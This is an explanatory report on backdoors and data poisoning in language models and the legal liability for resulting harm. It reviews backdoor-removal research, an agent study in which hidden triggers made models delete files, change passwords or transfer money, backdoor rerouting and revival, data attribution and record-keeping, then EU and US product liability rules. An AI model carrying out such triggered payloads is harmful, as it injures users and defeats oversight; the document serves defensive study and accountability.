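| Pruning the smallest adapter weights | Nothing about the attack | 84% → 75%; 93% → 92%; 78% → 71% | Little |
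| Planting and removing a known backdoor | The attack's goal | 84% → 1%; 93% → 7%; 78% → 2% | None measured |
| Targeted pruning | The attack's goal | 65% → 3% on average | About 3% |
| Adding and unlearning ordinary data | Nothing about the attack, but needs clean data | 93–99% → about 1% | Perplexity on simple stories rose by 11–25% |

Latent adversarial training looks for changes to a model's internal activity that would cause bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, but has to guess what behaviour it causes. BEEAR, a method of this kind, removed most of one backdoor but left the model almost useless.

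Iwahana and colleagues weaken an unknown backdoor by planting a second, "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger and then training the dummy away. They had found that different triggers with the same goal change a model's internal activity in similar directions. The cosine similarity between these changes, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.8–1.0 in the middle and later layers for triggers of the same type, and often 0.6–0.8 for different types. The developer first fine-tunes the model on 200 examples that plant the dummy backdoor, then on 200 in which the model refuses harmful requests despite the dummy trigger.

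The method is less useful if the developer guesses the backdoor's goal incorrectly. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who knows about it and tries to build a backdoor that works through different internal changes.

Li and colleagues' targeted pruning method first searches for a short string that makes a model treat a harmful request like a harmless one. It then finds the neurons whose activity changes most when the string is present and shrinks those neurons' weights. This affected only about 0.1% of neurons, but about 10% of attacks still worked on one Llama model after pruning. The search also kept a string only if it worked at least 90% as well as the original trigger, and a real defender wouldn't know how well the original trigger worked.

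Rachapudi and colleagues avoid having to guess the goal. They train the model on some ordinary science questions and then make it unlearn them, which also disrupts the backdoor. Their result is the most surprising in the table and needs to be replicated, especially because the paper gives different model sizes in its text and its results.

In all three papers, the researchers' own method did best, but a rival method could do well in one test and badly in another. Fine-tuning left an average attack success rate of 54% in one of Li and colleagues' models and 1% in another. In Rachapudi and colleagues' tests, an earlier method that plants and removes a known backdoor left a rate of 13–27%. A published figure may not apply to a different model or backdoor.

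### The August 2026 study of agents

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach on agents, with a defender who knew neither the trigger nor the payload. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, tools for tasks such as managing files and bank accounts. The triggers included the user's location, network address and language. The payloads included deleting a file, changing a password and transferring money. Before any defence was applied, the agents carried out the payload almost every time the trigger was present and almost never without it.

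In each of 115 experiments, researchers planted a second backdoor in a model that already had one. This alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The researchers report that 15 others persisted, 10 partly survived and 19 were "rerouted", meaning that the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's payload. These 44 backdoors are 38% of the total, but an erasure rate of 56% would leave 44%, so the exact share erased is uncertain.

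The next step was to train away the second backdoor. In 22 runs, the model learned to ignore the second trigger and continue the user's task. In 18 others, it learned to say that it had noticed the trigger and then refuse the harmful action. The original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of the 22 runs and 14 of the 18. Training the model to ignore the trigger lowered its success rate on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points. Before any fine-tuning, it had completed only 50–69% of them.

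An original backdoor never persisted when the second one had the same type of trigger (for example, when both were locations), although it was sometimes rerouted. This may be partly because Huang and colleagues trained the model to signal each trigger with a set phrase, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. A real attacker would have no reason to train the model to do this.

Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, adding a new one erased the originals in only 28 of 78 cases (36%). Training the new one away then brought the originals below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. Removing one of the attacker's own backdoors, as if the defender had discovered its trigger, brought the others below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. It failed to do so in the other eight, so fixing one backdoor does not guarantee that the rest are gone.

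All these results come from one model and one set of simulated tasks.

### Why an ASR of zero on a known trigger is not enough

An attack success rate (ASR) measures how often a trigger causes one particular payload, so it can fall to zero while the trigger still causes another. After rerouting, for example, a user's location might make the agent transfer money instead of deleting a file. Someone who checked only for deleted files would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

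Huang and colleagues also looked at the words that a repaired model's internal activity favoured at each layer. In the example they show, the model answered normally, but traces of the original trigger remained in the middle layers. These traces don't prove that the payload could return, but Sanderson and colleagues had already shown that poison in a later training stage can revive a backdoor that clean training had made inactive. The main experiments on all these removal methods stop soon after the repair, so they don't show whether the behaviour would return after a customer's next round of fine-tuning.

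Triggers other than the original may also activate a backdoor. In one of Li and colleagues' models, the full trigger worked in 70% of tests and a three-letter fragment worked in 32%. Their search also found garbled strings that were unrelated to the original triggers but worked about as well on average. Some of these strings may be jailbreaks that would also work on a clean model, since Hughes and colleagues found such jailbreaks with a similar search. Either way, a developer who tests only the known trigger would miss them.

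Iwahana and colleagues measured each attack success rate on only 99 prompts, so even a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

### Did the model cause the outcome?

Suppose the hospital in the triage example believes a patient was harmed because the model ranked them too low. An investigator needs a log of the model's input, its output, the version running and what the staff did next. The staff's actions matter because the ranking made no difference if a doctor saw the patient immediately anyway.

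With the log and the exact weights, the investigator can rerun the case. A language model often chooses its words partly at random, so one rerun proves little. Rerunning it many times shows how often this version makes the mistake.

The investigator also needs a clean version of the model to separate the effect of the poison from ordinary error. In the earlier example, the bias raised the share of urgent patients ranked too low from 4% to 5%. Among 2,800 urgent patients a year, that means 140 errors instead of 112, so 28 of the 140, or one in five, are due to the bias. Without a clean version, nobody can tell which 28, and whether a one-in-five chance is enough to support a particular patient's claim depends on the legal burden of proof.

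### Did particular data cause the behaviour?

Once investigators know the trigger or the biased answer, they can test saved checkpoints to find when the behaviour appeared. If the behaviour persists once it appears, they can search 1,000 checkpoints in about ten rounds of testing by repeatedly halving the range. They can then use a dataset snapshot, a frozen copy of the training data, to see what the model was being trained on when the behaviour appeared.

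For the two agents whose backdoor appeared only after clean fine-tuning, this search would wrongly point to the harmless fine-tuning examples. Investigators could reduce this risk by giving every checkpoint the same fine-tuning before testing it. Rachapudi and colleagues describe a related method, POTS, which fine-tunes checkpoints on clean data and looks for unusual changes in the weights. They warn that it can treat poison present from early in training as normal.

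Influence functions refine the influence estimates used in data filtering by adding a correction, H⁻¹, to the comparison of gradients:

influence of x on b ≈ ∇L(b) · H⁻¹∇L(x)

In this formula, x is the training example, b is the behaviour, and L is the model's error. The Hessian, H, measures how the gradient for each weight changes as the other weights change. For a model with a billion weights, it has 10^18 entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the error, which is rarely true of language models.

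*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods on a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on invented facts. Because the facts were invented, the researchers knew which documents had taught each one. When a single document taught each fact, a method called TRAK found it about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, TRAK found less than 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, found 70% in the first case and 45% in the second. These drops are a problem for poisoning investigations, because an attacker may spread the same claim over hundreds of pages.

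Standard methods fall short partly because they average over a whole document, although only a few words state the fact. They also give little weight to words that the model already predicts confidently, and these may be the words it learned from the document. Correcting for both added 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method, to the share of documents found. When Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents on an existing benchmark and retrained the model, factual accuracy fell by at most 46%, even with the improved methods.

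Sindlinger and colleagues checked the ten training sentences ranked highest by influence methods for each answer. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of these sentences contained the pattern, but for facts, at most 35% mentioned both halves of the fact. In the Wikipedia model, two thirds of one method's top sentences mentioned only one half. An investigator tracing a false claim about a drug might therefore be led to pages that merely name the drug. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such mistakes could lead to "unwarranted blame". They used small models and trained each one only once.

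*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) similarly cites recent studies that found influence estimates only weakly matched the actual effect of removing data from large language models. The best way to check an estimate is to retrain the model. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compares its estimates with the results of training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 100 different halves of a dataset. Doing the same with a leading commercial model would be too expensive for anyone.

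An influence score is therefore a reason to examine a document, but only weak evidence that the document caused the harm. If investigators know the trigger phrase, searching the snapshot for it takes less computation than scoring influence and is often more reliable. In Yu and colleagues' tests, word-matching did better than most influence methods. Word-matching would not help find poisoned documents that contain neither the trigger nor the payload.

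### Who supplied the data?

Investigators need provenance records to identify who supplied poisoned data, because no analysis of the weights can do so. Such records include the web address and download time of a page, the account that submitted a rating, or the contractor who wrote an example. Even with these records, investigators may identify the wrong person. The owner of a news site didn't necessarily write the comments on it, and a lapsed domain may have had a new owner when the developer downloaded the page. Investigators would also need the site's logs or the domain's ownership history, which the developer doesn't control.

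### Records that must exist before the harm

Most of this evidence can't be recreated later, so someone has to save it before there is any sign of trouble.

| Record | What it can show years later |
|---|---|
| Inputs, outputs, settings and model version for each use | What the model did in a particular case |
| Staff decisions and patient outcomes | Whether the output affected what happened |
| The weights of every version in use, including fine-tuned and compressed copies | Whether the behaviour can be reproduced |
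| Release tests and scans, with their exact prompts | What the developer checked, and what it could have noticed |
| Checkpoints, training code, random seeds and the order of the data | When the behaviour appeared |
| A snapshot of the data as used, with a hash of each item | What the model learned from |
| The source, download time and contributor of each item, and any later edits | Who may have supplied or changed it |

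The developer and the hospital each hold only some of these records, so their contract should say who keeps what, and for how long. Because the developer may have a motive to change its records after an accident, it could deposit hashes of the files with an outside body at release. A court could then check that the files are still the originals. The developer would still need to keep the files, because nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash.

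Storing a model's training data and checkpoints costs little compared with training it. The largest model in the 250-document experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Those tokens would take up about a terabyte as plain text, and 1,000 checkpoints of the model would take up about 26 terabytes. Privacy may be a greater obstacle than cost, since a hospital can't keep every patient record indefinitely for a possible investigation.

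In the triage example, the data from 2026 would have to survive until the hospital discovered the problem in June 2031. A developer that deleted its training data two years after release would have done so in January 2029, the month the harm began.

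## Who is liable when the harm appears years later?

An injured patient will usually seek compensation from the model's developer, because whoever poisoned the data may never be found. In the European Union, someone physically injured by a defective model released after 8 December 2026 doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. But the right to compensation normally ends ten years after release, so these rules may not cover harm from a backdoor that stays dormant for longer. American law varies by state. In both places, people who have lost only money, or who face a risk that has not yet caused harm, have weaker claims than people with physical injuries.

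### The possible defendants

To succeed in a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person or company, and thereby caused damage of a kind the law compensates. Under strict product liability, the claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

| Defendant | What a claimant might argue about fault | Position under the EU's strict rules |
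|---|---|---|
| Poisoner | Harmed people deliberately | Not covered, unless also the model's supplier |
| Data supplier | Failed to check its workers or sources | Unsettled |
| Model developer | Skipped checks a careful developer would have made | Liable as the manufacturer |
| Fine-tuner | Trained on unchecked records or failed to retest | Liable as a manufacturer if the change was substantial |
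| Deployer, such as a hospital | Ignored warning signs in its outcomes | Usually not liable, unless it built or substantially changed the model |

Courts judge carelessness by what was reasonable at the time. For the invented triage model, a court would look at what a careful developer did in 2026 and January 2027. By then, researchers had been warning about poisoning for years, and Microsoft's scanner could find many simple backdoors. A developer that checked nothing would find that hard to justify, but one that ran good scans and found nothing might have been careful enough, even though patients were later hurt.

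American courts sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a defendant is negligent if it omitted a precaution and

B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, omitting a precaution is negligent if its cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of that harm (L). Suppose a check costs $200,000 and would remove a 1% chance of a $50 million loss. The expected saving is $500,000, so omitting the check would be negligent. If the probability were 0.1%, the expected saving would be only $50,000, and omitting the check would not be negligent. Because no loss from poisoned training data has been confirmed, the two sides could argue for very different values of P.

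### What the EU Directive covers

The strict rules are in the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It treats software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet, and names AI developers as manufacturers. It replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software.

As first published, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old directive covered those from before that date. Neither covered products released on the day itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed the gap by changing the new directive's date to 8 December. The date a product reached the market determines which directive applies, so data poisoned in 2026 can still lead to liability under the new rules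 if the model came out in January 2027.

Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for work.

If a poisoned agent deleted someone's family photographs, the owner could use the Directive to claim the cost of recovering them. A company whose agent ran an attacker's program could not recover its own losses this way, and neither could a hospital that had to replace its triage model. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under the Directive, though other laws may cover them.

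The Directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds a model released this way into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects. Using such a model is therefore a considerable legal risk, because the company can't pass a patient's claim back to a publisher who is not liable.

A data supplier's liability is less clear. The Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the product, and its definition of a component includes intangible items. But according to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, information is not a product. A labelling contractor could argue that it supplied only information, which training turned into something else.

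A fine-tuner becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a model outside the original developer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI on one's own data could count as substantial modification. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Fine-tuning a general chatbot to rank emergency patients would probably meet this test, but a small vocabulary update probably would not.

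The fine-tuner can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product it did not change. This defence fits machinery better than language models. A company that trained a separate adapter could at least show that the original weights were untouched. If its training had altered every weight, or had activated a backdoor of the kind Gloaguen and colleagues built, it would find it much harder to separate its own contribution from the developer's.

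### Proving the defect and its effect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A triage system with a backdoor that sends urgent patients to the back of the queue is clearly defective. A bias that raises the error rate from 4% to 5% is a harder case, because people know that triage is imperfect and the law may not set an acceptable rate.

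Courts must consider a product's ability to learn after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The recitals also allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. For software, this could greatly help later claimants, since every copy of a version has the same weights. The comparison would be weaker for copies that customers had compressed or fine-tuned.

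The burden of proof still lies with the claimant, although the developer has most of the evidence. Once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it has. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. If the developer fails to disclose this evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

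The Directive, however, contains no general duty to keep training data. If the triage developer deleted its 2026 data in January 2029, it could say in 2031 that the data was no longer at its disposal. National rules on destroyed evidence may help the patient, particularly if the developer deleted the data after learning of a problem. Otherwise the court may have to decide without the data.

A court also presumes a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. A missing log that the law required would be enough to meet the first condition. The second will rarely help claimants harmed by poisoned models, because the models' errors are seldom obvious.

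In technically complex cases, the Directive also requires the court to presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving it despite disclosure. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity and say that the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can rebut all these presumptions.

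It isn't obvious how they would apply to a small bias. The probability that the bias caused a particular error is:

probability of causation = (error rate with the bias − error rate without it) ÷ error rate with the bias

If a bias raises the error rate from 4% to 5%, the probability that it caused a given patient's error is 20%, assuming that it only adds errors. If a backdoor raised the error rate to 50% among patients whose referral forms contained the trigger, the probability for those patients would be 92%. A patient in the second case could probably prove causation without any presumption. In the first case, most people would not call it likely that the bias caused the error.

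That patient might rely on a different presumption. Once the court finds a product defective, it presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". Delayed treatment is what one would expect from a triage model that ranks urgent patients too low. The developer would reply that delayed treatment is equally typical of the model's ordinary errors, and that four in five of these patients would have waited anyway.

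In the triage example, the bias accounts for 28 of the 140 urgent patients ranked too low each year. If all 140 were injured and the presumption succeeded for all of them, the developer would pay for five times the harm it caused. If the developer rebutted it every time, the 28 people injured because of the bias would get nothing. Paying each patient a fifth of their loss would make the total correct, but the Directive does not provide for that.

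### The developer's defences

A developer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist at release. A dormant backdoor was in the weights from the start, so this defence does not fit it. The developer also cannot use the defence when the defect comes from software within its control, including updates, or from a lack of updates needed for safety. A product remains within the developer's control as long as the developer can supply updates. A company that hosts its model and updates it every month is therefore responsible for poison introduced by any of those updates.

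The developer also can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the poisoner. Under the Directive, a third party's act or omission does not reduce liability when a defect also contributed to the damage. The same rule applies if a hospital failed to notice the errors, although the developer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards under national law. Only fault by the injured person, or by someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the payment. Contract terms that limit liability don't affect the patient's claim.

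The defence most likely to matter is the state-of-the-art defence, often called the development risk defence. A developer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the developer knew. If a published scanner would have found the backdoor, the defence would fail even if the developer had never heard of the scanner.

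The Directive refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" while it was within the manufacturer's control. If nobody could have found the triage backdoor in January 2027, but researchers published a method in 2030 that would have revealed it, the developer would argue that it only has to show the backdoor was undiscoverable in 2027. Patients injured in 2031 would argue that the developer still controlled the model and should have applied the new method. The recital on this defence mentions only the period of control, which favours the patients, but a court will have to decide which reading applies.

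Two older judgments, both on the 1985 directive, suggest that the defence may be narrower than developers hope. In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a crack that inspection had missed. It held that the defence covers dangers nobody could have known about, not a known danger that goes undetected in a particular item. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English court reached a similar result for patients infected with hepatitis C through transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the infection, but for part of the period no test could show which bags did.

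A poisoned model seems similar to those blood bags, because developers know that web data may contain poison even if they can't tell which documents do. If courts follow this reasoning, a developer could not use the fact that a backdoor was undetectable as an excuse, because the general danger was well known. A developer could answer that a kind of poisoning unlike any in the literature is an unknown danger rather than a missed example of a known one.

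### Deadlines in the triage case

The injured person has three years to sue, starting when they knew, or reasonably should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that may be liable. A separate ten-year period runs from the product's release whatever the person knew. The last date for starting a claim is therefore the earlier of two dates:

date of awareness + 3 years, or date of release + 10 years

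The ten-year period extends to 25 years if the person could not sue in time because a personal injury was latent, meaning its symptoms were slow to emerge. The table applies these rules to the triage model, released in January 2027. The last row covers the case in which the developer substantially modified the model and re-released it in January 2033.

| What happens | Last date to start a claim |
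|---|---|
| A patient injured in 2029 learns in June 2031 that the model was to blame | June 2034 |
| The hospital keeps quiet, and the same patient learns this in June 2036 | January 2037 |
| Treatment delayed in 2029 causes kidney damage, which shows no symptoms until June 2039 | June 2042 |
| A patient knows of an injury in 2029, but nobody connects it with the model until June 2039 | January 2037 |
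| The backdoor stays dormant until June 2039 and then injures a patient at once | January 2037 |
| The same happens with the version released in January 2033 | June 2042 |

The 2039 cases have very different outcomes. The patient with kidney damage has three years from learning the facts to claim, within a 25-year period that lasts until January 2052, but would need medical evidence that the symptoms emerged slowly. The next patient waited just as long for an answer but does not get the extension, because it covers only hidden injuries and here only the cause was hidden. In the fifth row, the right to compensation ends more than two years before the patient is hurt.

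A new version restarts the ten-year period only if it is a substantial modification, which routine updates are not. A court might also have to decide whether a copy first supplied in 2033 gets its own release date if the software has not changed since 2027. The Directive defines release as the first time a product becomes available on the EU market, but the definition has no rule for identical copies of software.

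If the developer had released the model in November 2026, the 1985 directive, which has no extension for latent injuries, would apply. In March 2026, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive's ten-year limit in a case about a progressive disease. Linklaters' *CJEU clarifies time limits under the EU Product Liability Directive* explains that the court's adviser had argued that the limit denied such claimants access to a court. The judges answered that strict liability has to end at some point because it places a heavy burden on manufacturers, and that claimants can stop the ten-year period from running by starting proceedings. People who don't yet know they are injured are unlikely to do that in time.

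The judges also rejected the idea that the three years begin only when an illness has stabilised. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Application of limitation periods under the PLD* adds that the period can begin before the claimant knows the full extent of the harm. The new Directive uses much the same wording, so a patient who learns of a slight injury and its cause in 2031 should not wait to see whether it gets worse.

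Claimants who miss the ten-year limit may still be able to sue for fault under national law. Dilworth (2026), in *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long stop provisions of the PLD*, notes that the court allowed claims for keeping a product on the market despite known defects, or for lack of due care, alongside strict-liability claims. German law allows such claims for personal injury up to 30 years after the wrongful act. It also generally requires the manufacturer to disprove fault once the claimant has shown a defect, a rule that dates from a 1968 case about contaminated poultry vaccine. A German patient injured in 2039 would therefore still have a realistic claim, but a developer with good records of its checks might defeat it.

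### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Each member state must write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by late summer Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany published its act on 27 October. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had still not published a draft as of 4 December. A private person generally can't rely on a directive against a company until national law implements it, so patients in countries that miss the deadline may have to base their claims on older law or seek compensation from the state for the delay.

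The Directive mostly forbids states from being stricter or more lenient, but lets them restrict the development risk defence. Finland's draft law excludes it. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine states that have chosen to keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, some with exceptions for particular sectors. If nobody could have discovered the triage backdoor, a patient in Helsinki might win a case that a patient in Berlin injured by the same model would lose.

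According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will be able to order third parties to disclose evidence. A patient could then seek records from the data supplier without suing it. If the supplier refuses, the court can penalize it but does not presume that the model was defective. Another new procedure lets an independent expert examine training data or source code before the opposing side sees it.

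Parliament added third-party disclosure late. At a hearing in April, the law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted that Germany had the power to introduce it (Bundestag, *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet*, 2026). The Directive's recitals support Parliament's decision, because they list disclosure by third parties among the matters the Directive does not regulate.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped people suing for fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. It could also have covered financial loss and discrimination, which the Product Liability Directive leaves out.

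The European Parliament debated the matter again in October 2026. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act sets safety duties without giving injured people a right to compensation, so it does not replace a liability law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, said some members see gaps where companies' experiments harm outsiders. The Product Liability Directive would probably not cover harm from a model during internal testing, since the developer would not yet have put the model on the market.

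Italy has acted on its own with a decree that has been in force since 30 September 2026. It gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and the right to sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) says the commission's consultation runs until 14 January 2027, with a final report expected late that year.

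### Late and uncertain harm in the United States

In the United States, liability for injuries is governed mainly by state law. Most states have some form of strict product liability, but courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot's design to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. The ruling came early in the case, and other courts don't have to follow it.

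American law distinguishes between manufacturing defects and design defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the maker is liable no matter how careful it was. For a design defect, the claimant often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided a foreseeable risk. A backdoor resembles a manufacturing defect because the developer never intended it. The developer could reply that every copy of the model behaves identically, which is typical of a design defect. The classification could decide a case where nobody could have detected the poison.

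In many states, **the discovery rule** starts the time limit for suing when the claimant discovered, or reasonably should have discovered, the injury and its likely cause. If a patient was injured in 2029 but could not have known about the model until June 2031, the time limit would start in June 2031.

**Statutes of repose** can take that advantage away. They end the right to sue a fixed time after an event such as the sale, whatever the claimant knew. In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), homeowners learned in 2009 that chemicals from a former factory had contaminated their well water. The factory's owner had sold the site in 1987, and the Supreme Court allowed North Carolina's ten-year limit to bar their claims. Texas allows 15 years for product claims, and some states have no such statute for products or make exceptions for latent diseases. A patient's ability to sue could therefore depend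 more on the state where they were treated than on how well the backdoor was hidden.

The developer could argue that the poisoning was an **intervening criminal act**, a defense that the EU Directive rules out. A deliberate crime by someone else can break the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the injury, but it usually does not if the defendant should have guarded against that very crime. Poisoning is the main reason to check training data for malicious content, and a decade of published attacks makes it easier to foresee. The developer could point out that nobody had confirmed a real loss from poisoning, but a court may still decide that the danger was foreseeable.

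**The economic loss rule** generally prevents people from suing in negligence or product liability for purely financial loss. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court applied it to ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. A hospital that had to buy a new triage model would similarly have to rely on its contract with the developer, which may limit what it can recover. The rule does not prevent an injured patient from suing.

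**Standing** is an obstacle for people who discover a backdoor before it harms them. Federal courts hear only claimants with a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Supreme Court allowed only those people to claim damages for the false alerts. The risk that the agency might send out the error was not enough for the other 6,332. Patients of a hospital whose triage model contained a dormant backdoor would face the same objection. They might still get a court order barring the hospital from using the model if the risk was imminent and substantial, and state courts can apply their own rules on standing.

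**Market-share liability** comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but she could not tell which of about 200 companies had made it. California's Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the drug her mother took.

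Market-share liability is a poor fit for a patient who can't identify the source of the poison, because every DES maker sold essentially the same harmful drug, while most data suppliers will have sold clean data. Dividing the cost by market share would make innocent suppliers pay for one supplier's poison. *Sindell* fits better if several developers trained on the same poisoned dataset and the hospital can no longer tell from its logs whose model ranked the patient. Even then, several states have rejected the doctrine.

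A patient with a 20% probability of causation would also struggle in most American courts, which require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Under the earlier formula, the probability passes 50% only if the error rate more than doubles. Some states allow compensation for a lost chance of recovery, but mainly in claims against doctors and hospitals.

### Claims for discrimination

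A bias that operates without a trigger in a lending or hiring model may break discrimination law without causing physical injury. EU rules on racial equality cover employment and access to goods and services. They prohibit a neutral practice that puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless its user can justify it. Once the claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove there was none. The claimant doesn't need to show that anyone poisoned the model or meant to discriminate.

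American law has a similar theory, called disparate impact, for employment and housing. Its use in credit is disputed because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to end it under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In April of that year, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but his order does not stop private people from suing.

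The developer of a model may be liable as well as the company that uses it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose screening software many employers used. A federal court in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, and in 2025 let the applicant notify others who might join his age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

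Short deadlines are the main weakness of these claims. A worker usually has 180 or 300 days to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and a borrower has five years from the violation to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The lender in the earlier example could detect a bias of two percentage points in about 22 months, within the deadline, but would need 85 months to detect a bias of one point. By then, the earliest applicants could no longer sue. If an employer took as long to detect the same biases, its earliest applicants would miss the deadline to file a charge in both cases.

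### AI liability bills in the United States

Two bills in Congress would change developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about those systems. A patient injured by the triage model would have a clearer claim against the developer under the AI LEAD Act, but the RISE Act could leave the patient able to sue only the hospital.

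Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so a developer could blame whoever poisoned the training data. Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far* reports that lawmakers proposed further AI safeguards in the summer and early autumn of 2026.

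### Should developers pay for defects that nobody could find?

Supporters of strict liability argue that someone has to bear the loss, and that the developer can bear it better than the patient. The developer chose the data, earns money from the model and can spread the cost over all its customers. The patient can't inspect the model and may not know that the hospital uses one. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament quoted by Stanciuc, compares AI with phone chargers. When a charger explodes, she argues, people hold the manufacturer liable rather than calling the charger innovative.

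Opponents reply that liability can't make a company avoid a danger it can't detect. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable, at least in certain simple networks. A developer that had run every known test would still have to pay, so its prices would rise, or it might keep a useful medical product off the market. The German chamber of industry and commerce warned at the April hearing that the reform could make products more expensive. Linklaters, defending the ten-year cutoff, also raises the concern that manufacturers need a limit they can insure.

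Inspecting the finished model is only one way to reduce the risk, which weakens the argument about detection. Developers can also use fewer anonymous sources, keep better records, or decline to sell a model for emergency medicine until they know more about the training data. Liability for undetectable defects encourages these precautions and gives the industry a reason to fund better detection. Under a development risk defence, companies as a group benefit when detection research moves slowly, though no single company gains from its own ignorance.

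The objection about cost is harder to answer. A large developer may be able to pay a hundred injury claims, but a small company that fine-tuned someone else's model could go bankrupt over poisoning it had no realistic chance of detecting. Its patients would get nothing from it. The Directive lets member states set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people who can't get compensation from anyone. The German parliament has asked its government to consider a privately financed fund and compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers, but the request is not binding.

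## Which insurance policy answers, and for which year?

Which policy covers harm from a poisoned model depends largely on whether the claimant calls the event an attack, a defect, a professional error or discrimination. The year depends on the type of policy. An occurrence policy covers injuries that happen during the policy period, while a claims-made policy covers claims made during it. In the triage example, this could determine whether the developer's 2029 or 2031 policy applies. New AI exclusions could also leave the developer without cover in either year.

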